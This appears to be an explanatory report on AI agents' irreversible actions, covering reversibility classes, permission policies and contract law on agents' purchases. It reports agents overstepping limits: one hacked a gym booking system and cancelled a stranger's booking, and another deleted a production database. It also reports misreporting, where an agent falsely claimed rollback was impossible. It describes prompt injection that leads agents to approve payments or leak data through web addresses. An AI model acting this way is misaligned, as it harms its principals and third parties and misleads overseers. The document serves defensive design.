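# Irreversible commitments made by AI agents and the permissions that limit them

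## How an AI agent's actions come to bind the person it acts for

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools without a person carrying out each step. People and companies now use agents to buy goods, book travel, open accounts and change the software that runs their businesses. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Much of an agent's work, such as searching, summarising or writing a draft that nobody sends, has no lasting effect. Other acts, called commitments, leave the principal with a duty, a cost or a changed situation. These effects can last much longer than the task itself, as when an agent spends a few minutes signing its principal up for a year-long service.

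Researchers have not settled on one definition of "agent". *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses "agent" to mean an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents already in use, notes that a chatbot mostly does harm when a person acts on its output, while an agent can do harm directly. For example, someone who gets bad travel advice from a chatbot still has to buy the wrong ticket themselves, whereas an agent can buy it for them.

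### From one sentence to a chain of tool calls

An AI agent is usually built around a language model, which by itself only produces text. Developers add code that connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a computer's controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the tools and this code together "scaffolding". A tool call is a single request by the agent to a program or service, such as "send this payment" or "delete this file". The model reads the user's request and writes a tool call, then the code runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing the next one. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or something stops it.

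If a manager types "Get me to Lisbon for Thursday's meeting", the agent might read her calendar, search for flights, open the cheapest fare, fill in her passport details from a saved profile, pay with the card on file, and email her host to confirm the arrival time. Reading the calendar and searching for fares change nothing, but paying and emailing do, and she gave neither a price limit nor a type of fare. For purchases, a mandate can fill part of that gap. A mandate is a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy and within what limits.

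The chain works because the agent holds the manager's credentials, which are the keys, tokens or passwords that let their holder act on a system. Agents log in to services with secret keys or tokens, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. If the token is valid, the airline's system receives an order from the manager's account, charged to her card, with little to distinguish it from one she typed herself. Credentials can also let an agent take more destructive actions. In April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, a coding agent reportedly used a broadly scoped token to delete a car-rental software company's live database, which its hosting company later helped to recover.

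Outsiders can also leave a principal with commitments it never asked for by manipulating its agent. One method is prompt injection, which places text in what an agent reads in order to change what it does. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden instructions lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Its guidance also describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in that agent's workflow can change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because every action ran under the agent's trusted identity.

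This can also happen without an attacker. In August 2026 an Australian man named Andrew asked his assistant, built on the agent software OpenClaw, to book him into a morning gym class. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026), which relays reporting by the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, reports that the agent used a flaw in the booking software to book classes months ahead, further than the gym permits. The agent also cancelled the booking of the customer at the top of the waiting list, which moved Andrew from fourth place to third. When he asked it to reverse the cancellation, it replied, "bad news — I can't add them back."

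The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) used the report to illustrate specification gaming, in which an agent takes a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user meant. The report rests largely on Andrew's account and the messages he received, and neither Anthropic, whose model the agent used, nor the maker of the booking software had responded to Engadget. It still illustrates why a one-sentence request is a poor place to set the limits on an agent's authority. Engadget wonders what Andrew should have typed instead, since nobody asking for a gym class thinks to add that the assistant must not hack anything or remove other people from the list.

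### What makes an action hard to take back

Stopping the agent undoes none of this. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on how agents could change course mid-task, distinguishes an agent's epistemic state, which is the instructions, results and beliefs accumulated in its context, from the world state, which is whatever its actions have changed outside. According to the paper, deleting text from the context always rolls back the epistemic state, but the world state rolls back only in part, depending on which actions produced it. Closing the program or starting a new conversation therefore clears the agent's record of the ticket but does not cancel the ticket itself.

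An agent's action can be hard to reverse in the outside world because the earlier state is lost, because the action created a legal or financial duty, or because another person has learned something from it or relied on it. These effects often occur together, but they call for different remedies.

State is lost when data disappears and no copy exists. *Remediation*, by the software writer Jack Vanlightly, describes a user who asked Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had succeeded, and each "move" to the non-existent folder destroyed a file. When the user asked the agent to undo the moves, it had nothing to move back. If the files had been copied five minutes earlier, the loss would have been a minor inconvenience. Of the obstacles to reversal, lost state is the one a principal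 can do the most about alone, provided it acts beforehand.

An agent's action can leave its principal with a duty even when all the data is intact. If an agent accepts a contract on its principal's behalf, the other party has a claim that remains after the confirmation email is deleted or the browser is closed. The duty ends through the contract's terms or the law, such as a refund right, a notice period, or a fee for leaving early. Many such commitments are compensable, meaning that a further action can make up for them at a known, limited cost, but that limit needs checking each time. In *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint on classifying agents' actions by how far they can be undone, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) caution that the existence of a refund operation does not by itself show that all the consequences are bounded.

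An agent's action can be hard to undo because other people learn from it or rely on it, and the principal does not control those people. Vanlightly notes that an email cannot be made unread once the wrong recipient has read it. Deleting a public message removes the text, but its readers still know what it contained. Withdrawing a published software package is harder still, because other developers may have built products on it, and those products can break. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that reverting a local file does not retract a release, and cancelling a tool call does not remove data that somebody has already copied. It recommends describing undo in terms of consequences, by asking what the customer, the vendor or the reader is left with.

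Anthropic examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate covers only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude itself classified the calls. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file dozens of times, adding many harmless calls to the total. Anthropic also looked at each call in isolation, and a call that starts a year-long subscription may look like any other submitted form.

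The percentage of tool calls that are irreversible is a bad guide to the risk of a whole job, because a low rate per call can add up over a long task. If irreversible calls fell at random, a task of 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one. That figure only illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't estimate the risk of any real task, since irreversible calls surely do not fall at random and probably cluster in jobs that involve customers, money or live systems.

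### Permission to act and the ability to undo

Most software controls what an agent may do by checking whether a credential allows a given call, then running or refusing it. That check doesn't cover what happens if the call was a mistake. According to Waghmare and Sufi, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, the principal can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. An audit log, for instance, may hold a complete record of what changed without giving the principal any power to change it back. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from no effect to irreversible, based on facts like these as well as the tool's name.

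The gym's booking software apparently accepted a cancellation of a stranger's booking, and the agent found no way to restore it. Even within a single company, the route an agent uses to make a change can matter more than its permission to make it. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes for the hosting company Railway that a storage volume deleted from its web dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, while a deletion through its programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since given the programming interface the same 48-hour delay. Before that change, an administrator who knew the dashboard could reasonably have believed that deletions on Railway were reversible, but those made through the programming interface, the route an agent was likely to take, were not.

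The principal also cannot rely on the agent to say what is recoverable. In the case of the lost files, Gemini CLI continued as if the files were safe in a folder that did not exist. Vanlightly also recounts how an agent from the coding company Replit deleted investor Jason Lemkin's production database and then told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. Two anecdotes do not give an error rate, but the agents erred in opposite directions, so it is hard for a principal to correct for such mistakes just by trusting agents more or less.

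### Three ordinary commitments

Three invented cases, all plausible work for a current agent, show how differently a commitment can behave after the agent has stopped.

The agent pays $400 for the non-refundable Lisbon flight, and the manager now has a seat in her own name and owes nothing more. If the meeting moves to Friday, she loses whatever part of the $400 the fare rules don't let her reuse. She could have known before the agent paid that she would lose at most the ticket price, unless other bookings, such as a hotel, depended on the flight.

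An agent might sign up for a design program that costs $100 a month with a 12-month minimum term. The total commitment is $1,200, but the card statement shows only $100, so a rule that blocks payments above $500 would not prevent it. The charges continue every month without another tool call, even if the agent is switched off. Cancelling the card stops the payments, but the principal still owes the money. The principal's exposure is the total it would lose if it tried to end the commitment at a given moment. After three payments, if the contract offers no early exit, that exposure is the remaining $900.

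Suppose an online shop asks its agent to tidy the customer database. The agent finds a column of old delivery notes that no program seems to read, writes a change that removes it, and submits the change to a deployment pipeline. The pipeline is a series of automated steps that carries code changes to production, the live system that users depend on. It runs the tests and applies the change to staging, a copy of the system where developers try changes first. It finds no fault, so it applies the change to production. The agent's last tool call only submitted the change, but its reach includes everything its actions set off automatically, including the removal of the column from the live database.

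By the time the agent stops, the notes are gone and new orders are arriving in the altered database. At the end of the month, a report that did use the notes fails. Reversing the code restores the column, but it is empty. Restoring last night's backup brings back the notes but deletes every order placed since, and those customers still expect their parcels. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem on a small scale in a test database. An agent's tool created a table, and someone else's entry went into it. Dropping the table, the obvious way to undo the agent's action, erased that entry while making the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted.

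### The order of the work

The Australian Signals Directorate guidance, issued by six agencies, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Agents are already used for more than this. Anthropic found agents deploying fixes to production web applications among the groups of tool calls it scored as riskier, although it could not tell every real action from a test. A principal that follows the agencies' advice still has to work out which tasks are low-risk, and it cannot do so from the request alone, even when the request sounds as low-risk as "Book a gym class".

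The principal first has to sort the agent's possible actions by whether anyone can undo them and what that would take. For actions that create duties, it then has to establish what those duties are and how long they last, because the subscription's $1,200 appears in the terms but not in the first payment. Once it knows those amounts, it can limit what the agent may spend. Next come limits on changes to live systems, which have to cover the pipeline as well as the agent's own calls. Approval points, where the agent must stop until a person agrees, come after these limits because people have limited attention and should save it for actions that are still dangerous within them. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched*, the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it warrants before it runs. Finally, the principal has to finish preparing for recovery before the agent's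 first run, while there is still an earlier state to save.

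## Sorting an agent's actions by how far they can be undone

### Reversibility in reinforcement learning

Years before language models could book flights, researchers in reinforcement learning were working out which actions a machine can undo. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error and receives a numerical reward for doing it well. A robot that knocks its workpiece off the table cannot practise again until someone puts it back, and researchers wanted fewer of these interruptions.

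In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies, or rules for choosing actions. The forward policy learned the task, and the reset policy learned to put everything back for the next attempt. Before each action, the software estimated how well the reset policy could recover from it. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the reset policy took over instead. When the reset policy earns 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, the estimate is the probability that the reset will succeed. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without adding steps to the solution. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training and eventually earned the same reward.

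The reset policy learned what it could not undo partly by getting stuck, which does little harm in a simulator. Learning refund rules the same way would be impractical, because an agent might have to buy a few hundred real flights.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, used a penalty instead of a veto. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β × d, where d measures how far the agent has disturbed the world and β sets how much that matters. A simple choice for d is the difficulty of returning to a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. That penalty reaches its maximum as soon as anything irreversible happens, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead measures how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

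$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

Here s_t is the current state, s′_t is the baseline state and S is the set of all possible states. R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, from 0 (never) to 1 (certainly). Taking the maximum with 0 prevents states that became easier to reach from offsetting those that became harder to reach.

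In a world with a single file, the two possible states are "present" and "deleted". If the agent deletes the file, the baseline is "present" and the current state is "deleted". The agent could reach both states from the baseline, but without a saved copy it can now reach only "deleted". The penalty is ½ × [(1 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.5. If a saved copy lets the agent restore the file, the penalty is 0. With several files and no copies, deleting one puts half of all possible states out of reach and deleting two puts three quarters out of reach, so the penalty grows with the number of files deleted.

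Krakovna and colleagues tested both penalties in a grid world where a box blocks the agent's path. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, and a slightly longer route leaves it movable. Agents with the simple penalty took the short route, while agents with relative reachability took the longer one. The choice of baseline also mattered. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent in a toy sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. This incentive disappeared when the baseline was instead what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step.

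The exact calculation requires knowing how reachable each state is from every other, which Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge is not tractable beyond grid worlds. Nobody can list all the states of an email account, a bank and a customer database, so for agents that use such tools, a person has to declare in advance what each tool changes and how to undo the change.

### Labels from the tool's maker

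The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools. Since March 2025, developers who offer tools through MCP have been able to attach labels called annotations to each one. Four of these are yes-or-no hints about whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties (Model Context Protocol, 2026). By default, a tool with no annotations counts as one that may destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside parties.

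A server's maker can apply a read-only label to a tool that deletes files, by mistake or on purpose. The Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, the definition programmers build on, therefore includes a warning never to base decisions about tools on annotations from untrusted servers. Many servers also provide no annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

Even accurate hints leave out most of what a principal needs to know about recovery. "Destructive" does not indicate whether a backup exists, who may restore it, what restoring it costs or how long that remains possible. A refundable hotel booking and a non-refundable one could carry the same four hints. A Model Context Protocol interest group is now assessing whether the hints are adequate and has six proposals for changes to consider.

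### Five classes of recovery

Waghmare and Sufi classify actions by how recoverable they are. The table lists each class with its test, the permission they suggest and an invented example.

| Class | Test | Suggested permission | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone | Reading a calendar |
| R1, restorable | The principal can put the earlier state back in full | Act, then notify | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
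| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved beforehand | Booking a room with a $30 cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Removing a colleague's access to an account |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the consequence or make it good | Never act alone | Emailing a price list to a customer |

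R1 has the strictest test because it lets an agent change things without asking. The earlier state must be exactly restorable, which means that a full record of it exists, the owner has the power to write it back, and no outsider has seen the change. Suppose an agent sets the wrong price in an online shop. The change fails the test if nobody kept the old price, or if only the company that hosts the shop can change prices back. Once a customer has ordered at the wrong price, the change is no longer R1, even if the owner can correct the price in seconds.

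When a call has several effects, it takes the class of the effect that is hardest to undo. A call that edits a private file and emails it to a client is R4 because of the email. Many tools can do both harmless and harmful things, so a tool's class starts from the broadest effect it can have, and rules lower it for narrow inputs that someone has identified as safe. Waghmare and Sufi warn against careless rules. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT, which normally reads data, can still change data by running functions that write.

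A tool that the registry does not cover is R4 unless trusted annotations justify a lower class. A principal can lower some actions to R1 by having a copy of the earlier state saved first. The software must confirm the copy before the call runs, and if the copy fails, the original class applies again. Saving a copy cannot lower the class of a disclosure.

### Sorting the flight, the subscription and the database change

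In the Lisbon booking, searching for fares is R0. Paying $400 for the ticket cannot be R1, because only the airline can return the money. It would be R2 if the fare allowed a change of day for a fixed $80, since the manager would know the cost of a remedy before the agent paid. But her fare is non-refundable, and a seat on Friday would cost whatever the airline charges that day. If the fare rules also bar her from reusing the ticket's value, the payment is R4, even though she can lose no more than $400 on the ticket.

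The email to her host is R4 too, because its purpose is to inform an outsider. Buying the ticket also gives the airline her passport details, so on a strict reading every flight booking could be R4. Waghmare and Sufi's specification counts intended disclosures but not notifications that merely accompany another change. They concede that this boundary needs clearer guidance, and passport details fall close to it.

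The design program is harder to sort, though its first payment is only $100. Submitting the sign-up form opens an account, takes that payment and creates an obligation to pay another $1,100. The obligation is the worst effect, so the class depends on its terms. If the contract can be cancelled for a $200 fee, the sign-up is R2. If the only way out is to persuade the vendor's staff, it is R3, and if there is no way out, it is R4. The tool call is the same in all three cases, so a classifier given only the tool's name and inputs cannot distinguish them. The sign-up should therefore stay at R4 until someone has read the terms.

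The online shop's agent submits a change to the code, which the shop can reverse by itself, so that call alone would be R1. But the pipeline then removes a column of delivery notes from the live database. The change is R3 if the shop has a backup from before it, because a person must copy the old notes into the live database without disturbing newer orders, and R4 if there is no backup.

To justify the R1 label, the shop would need to save the column just before the change and have a tested way to restore it while keeping the newer orders. Even then, a driver with no note to follow might already have left a parcel at the wrong door. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier does not detect what a call triggers elsewhere, so someone who knows the pipeline has to account for those effects when assigning the label.

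### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. It labels 333 of them R0 (they change nothing), 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4 (irreversible), so more than half of the 203 tools that can change anything are labelled irreversible. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible is compatible with this, because Anthropic counted the calls that agents made and the registry counts the available tools. The study is a preprint, and the labels are drafts prepared with AI help. The classifier passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the result shows only that the software follows them.

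Waghmare and Sufi could compare the draft label with a class derived from the tool's own hints for 481 tools. They translated read-only tools as R0, other tools that deal with outsiders as R4, and the rest as R3 if their changes were destructive and R1 if not. The two classes differed for 118 tools, about a quarter, with the hints giving the stricter class for 85 and the laxer one for 33. The mismatches included all 13 tools labelled R2, because no combination of hints means "can be made good at a known cost". More worryingly, ten tools that the registry labels R4 were marked as read-only in their hints, which translated to R0. The comparison used the protocol's November 2025 definitions, although a newer revision came out in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

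These mismatches do not show which side was right. The preprint's human review might have helped if it had been independent. Sufi, one of the preprint's two authors, reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. For 139 of those, he approved batches of ratings proposed by an AI system. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six.

The disagreements were concentrated in the middle of the scale. Sufi kept 28 of the 34 sampled R0 labels and 30 of the 34 R4 labels, but only one of the 31 R1 labels. He moved 15 of those to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Many of the disagreements came from assumptions about whether an outsider might see the change and who could reverse it. A single review that wasn't independent can't establish the registry's error rate. But R1 is the class that lets an agent make changes without asking, so a principal should check the R1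 labels first, against its own backups and access rights.

### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also tested how their scheme would have affected 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The runs came from the benchmarks AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. Attackers' instructions were present in 949 runs, and 47 of those met the benchmark's criteria for a successful attack. Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of the successes to a particular action. They counted how many of those actions each policy would have stopped for approval, and how often it would have interrupted the 1,209 runs with no attack.

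| Policy | Attack actions stopped, of 29 | Approval points in runs without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard combines the classes with a record of what the agent has done so far. Once the agent has read any data, the guard raises to R4 every call that could send data outside, unless all the call's destinations are on an approved list. That list was empty in the replay.

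The guard caught 11 more attack actions than the simpler policy, all because of how it treats web pages. To fetch a page, the agent has to send the page's address to a server. An attacker whose instructions reach the agent can have it put private data into that address, so the data leaves with the request. A policy that requires approval only before writing lets the request through because it counts fetching a page as reading. When Waghmare and Sufi had the guard treat web visits as ordinary reads, it stopped 18 attack actions, the same number as the simpler policy.

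Treating web visits as a possible leak is reasonable, but the replay is a poor guide to how often this would interrupt users. Across all 1,209 runs, the guard added only nine approval points. In the simulated workplace chat, where all 11 extra catches occurred, approval points in the 21 runs without an attack rose from 34 to 47. An agent that browses a lot could therefore ask for approval far more often than the overall figure suggests. The replay also cannot show that the guard would have prevented harm, because nobody was there to refuse the action, and people who see too many prompts may approve them without reading.

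### A score for each action

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for a way to undo each call that would change something before the agent makes it. A person first writes rules for how each tool's effects could be reversed. When the agent proposes a call, the software searches these rules for an inverse sequence, a list of later calls that should undo it, and checks some of their conditions against the current data. Each step in the sequence receives a score from 0 to 1.

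A step that exactly reverses an effect scores w, the rule-writer's confidence in that rule. A step that only compensates scores w × (1 − loss). With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss weight of 0.10, that is 0.855. An action that uses something up for good, or has an effect on outsiders, scores 0. The whole sequence takes the score of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi}\phi(u)$$

In the main tests, POLAR refused any call that scored below 0.80. The rule resembles Waghmare and Sufi's worst-effect rule, but unlike their label, the inverse sequence gives a person a proposed way to undo the call that they can inspect. The system does not run the sequence to check that it works. The score also combines how much can be recovered with how confident the rule-writer is of recovering it, so 0.80 could mean that the rule-writer is certain of losing a fifth of something's value, or is 80%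 confident of losing nothing.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. It raised the average task reward, a score for completing the customer's request, in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. In the airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points, while the two that had scored highest without POLAR scored lower with it. Five of the six models lost reward in retail, one of them by 0.24 points. In retail, the gate often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods because they affect outsiders, although the customer may have asked for the return.

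A further test by Kang and colleagues casts doubt on the airline gains. Using one small model, they restricted POLAR to rules for exact reversal. The airline rules included none of these, so the gate blocked almost every change. Task reward rose by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The margins of error overlap, so the test does not show that searching for a way to undo an action works better than refusing nearly every change. Task reward also does not measure harm, and nobody labelled the refused calls as dangerous or safe.

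### A ratio for the whole task

*Revisable by Design* moves from single actions to the set of tools an agent has for a task. Its reversibility ratio is:

$$\rho(T) = \frac{\text{tools for task } T \text{ that only read or are exactly reversible}}{\text{all tools for task } T}$$

Suppose the Lisbon agent can read a calendar, search fares, save a private draft, pay and send email. The first three actions count as read-only or reversible, so the ratio of such actions to all actions is 3/5. Removing the payment tool raises it to 3/4. A principal can calculate this ratio before the agent starts and use it to compare two sets of permissions quickly.

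However, the ratio ρ is a poor forecast of what the agent will do. According to the paper, a run of n actions should include at least (1 − ρ) × n that are compensable or irreversible, or at least 40 in a run of 100 when ρ is 0.6. That follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent that checks fares 98 times, pays once and sends one email has taken only two such actions. The ratio also ignores how much is at stake, so a tool that can spend $5 counts as much as one that can spend $50,000.

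More usefully, the paper advises that when a user changes the instructions partway through a task, the agent should go back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. In tests with simulated tools and the model DeepSeek-V3, this discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again, and the quality of the results was about the same (3.07 and 3.17 out of 5). An agent that leaves paying until last also gives its principal longer to change the plan for free, for example if the Lisbon meeting moves to Friday while the agent is still comparing fares.

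### Cases that are hard to sort

The classifications differ on messages. *Revisable by Design* lists a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class it as R4, because the recipient has already received it. The classifications differ in the same way on public posts. A correction may be enough if a post gave the wrong opening hours, but if it gave a customer's home address, neither correcting nor deleting it would help. R4 is the safer label for posting in general, since the same tool could post either kind of text.

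Deleting a post needs its own label. With a saved copy, the principal can publish the same text again, but the replies may be gone and old links may no longer work. The deletion is R2 if the principal accepts those losses, but it may be R4 if there is no copy of the text.

Any fixed label for closing a browser tab will be too strict for some pages or too lax for others. The registry labels the action R3, and Sufi rated a similar tool, which closes the browser, as R4. Closing a page of search results loses nothing, while closing a half-written application may lose an hour's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, whether a draft came back depended on how the page stored it and how the user reopened it.

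Some actions are easy to compensate for but still do serious damage. If a wholesaler's agent orders $200,000 of stock by mistake and the supplier accepts returns for a 2% fee, the order is R2, with a known remedy that costs $4,000. But if the refund takes three weeks, the wholesaler may be unable to pay its staff in the meantime. A thank-you email to the same supplier is R4, even though it has almost no consequences.

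Reversibility therefore cannot replace severity, meaning how much harm an action does and to whom. Waghmare and Sufi agree, noting that a compensable action can hurt people before the compensation arrives. Their own scale partly mixes the two, because R3 includes any change to access or availability, even one that takes a moment to reverse. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so losing a company's accounts counts as much as losing a shopping list. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to states that people value more.

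Severity alone does not work well either. In the replay, the policy that required approval only for high-severity actions stopped nine of the 29 attack actions. For each tool, a principal needs to record the reversibility class, with the conditions it depends on, and the largest loss that could occur before recovery is complete. The wholesaler could then let its agent place returnable orders of up to $5,000 alone and require approval for larger ones. It could also give standing permission for thank-you emails to a fixed list of suppliers, even though every such email is R4.

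## Establishing when an agent's purchase or promise is legally binding

The wholesaler whose agent orders $200,000 of stock by mistake owes the 2% return fee only if the order is legally binding. That depends partly on attribution, the rule that treats an automated system's act as the act of a particular person. It also depends on ordinary contract law, which sometimes releases a person from a contract based on a mistake.

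A smaller order shows where the rules differ. A user asks her agent to buy one $12 mug from an online shop. The agent orders 100, the shop's software accepts the order, and the shop charges her card $1,200. Neither she nor anyone at the shop sees the order before it goes through.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts rules for international trade, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is written for legislatures to enact and covers any computer system that can act without human review or intervention. Under Article 5, a party cannot escape a contract solely because no person reviewed what the system did. So the user cannot reject the mugs just because she never saw the order, though she can still rely on other grounds, such as fraud or mistake.

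Article 5 covers much more than online purchases. UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) lists offers, acceptances, notices and the rejection of an insurance claim among the actions a system can carry out. An agent whose only permission is to send email could commit its principal by answering "yes, we accept" to a supplier's quote.

Article 7 settles whose act it was. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, for example in the rules of an online marketplace, that procedure applies. Otherwise the act belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The factors the guide suggests considering include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the act. In the mug case these factors mostly point to the user, who set the task and would receive the mugs. An unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution.

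Attributing an agent's action to its user does not determine who finally bears the loss. According to the guide, Article 7 does not change contract law on mistakes, and the user may still have a claim against the company that supplied the agent.

Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the shop cannot rely on the order if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or ought to have known, that she did not expect it. She probably meets the first condition, since she asked for one mug. The second is harder to meet, because offices and cafés do buy 100 mugs and nothing in the order shows that she asked for one. Her position would be much stronger if the agent had sent the shop a signed mandate for one mug along with the order for 100.

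The same test applies when an outsider interferes with the agent. An order caused by a prompt injection on a web page would still be binding unless the shop knew or should have known that something was wrong. Article 8 does not specify which side has to prove what the shop knew or should have known.

These articles have no legal force until a legislature enacts them. In May 2026, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner still expected such legislation to take time and named no country that had passed it. Their draft, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, offers contract terms that businesses could use in the meantime. A principal should check its own country's law before relying on Article 8.

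### Electronic agents in American law

In the United States, the main text on the subject is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), published in 1999 by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. It is a model law, but every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's overview, *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA applies only when both parties have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their conduct.

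The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act defines "electronic agent" broadly enough to cover today's AI agents. Michigan's version, in the Michigan Legislature's *MCL 450.832*, covers a computer program that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to records "without review or action by an individual". The uniform law commissioners' official comments describe such a program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The commissioners also foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs that act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

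Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows two electronic agents to form a contract. Ohio's version, which the legal database Trellis reproduces in *Automated transaction contracts terms*, applies "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, as when someone buys from an automated checkout.

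Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act. According to the comments, this includes acts by the person's electronic agent. Anyone relying on the record can prove attribution in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure worked. The shop would probably point to the user's account, login and saved card. She could respond that a thief had used them, but it would not be enough to say that her own software had.

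The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 contains a similar rule. Under the clause that the web-agent company TinyFish quotes, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". For the 100 mugs, a court would still need other law, such as UETA's section 9 or the law of agency, to decide whether the software's act was the user's.

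### Whose mistake the error rule covers

UETA's error rule looks at first like the user's best defence. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives the rule a broad reading, under which people may avoid transactions their shopping agents enter into if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, even one they made themselves. On that reading, the user could cancel the 100 mugs because her agent never showed her the order.

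The statute's wording is narrower. Section 10(2), in the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, covers only an "error made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". It doesn't cover the mug buyer, because she correctly asked for one mug and her own agent made the error.

The commissioners' comments support the narrow reading by limiting section 10(2) to human error and treating a mistake by an electronic agent as a system error. A system error falls under a separate rule if the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught it. Otherwise, the general law of mistake applies, along with any contract between them. Official comments do not bind courts, but judges often use them to interpret uniform acts, and these comments match the act's text.

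The error rule would help if the user had typed "100" instead of "1" into a shopping assistant run by the shop, and the assistant had placed the order without letting her check it. To avoid the order, she would have to notify the shop promptly when she learned of the error, take reasonable steps to return the mugs, and not have used or benefited from them. The rule would not apply if the assistant had shown her a summary with a button to go back, because she could then have corrected the mistake.

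It is harder to tell whose agent a general-purpose assistant is when an AI company runs it. If the user types "100" by mistake, she is arguably dealing with the AI company's assistant as "the electronic agent of another person". But the assistant is buying for her, and the rule would cancel a sale by a shop that had no control over what the assistant showed her. A court could reasonably treat the assistant as her agent for the purchase.

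Maine's wording is slightly more favorable to users. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* refer to "the electronic agent of a person", without the word "another", so a user could argue that this includes her own agent. The error must still be one "made by the individual", so the argument might help someone who mistyped an instruction but not someone whose agent misread a correct one.

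The Future of Privacy Forum is right that the rule gives sellers and agent providers a reason to add confirmation prompts. But a principal should not give an agent a larger budget in the belief that UETA will cancel the agent's mistakes. The principal must usually rely instead on the law of mistake, which offers much less protection. American courts generally excuse a one-sided mistake only in limited circumstances, such as when the other party had reason to know of it. A court may also decide that the principal accepted the risk by letting the agent buy unsupervised.

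### Two court cases

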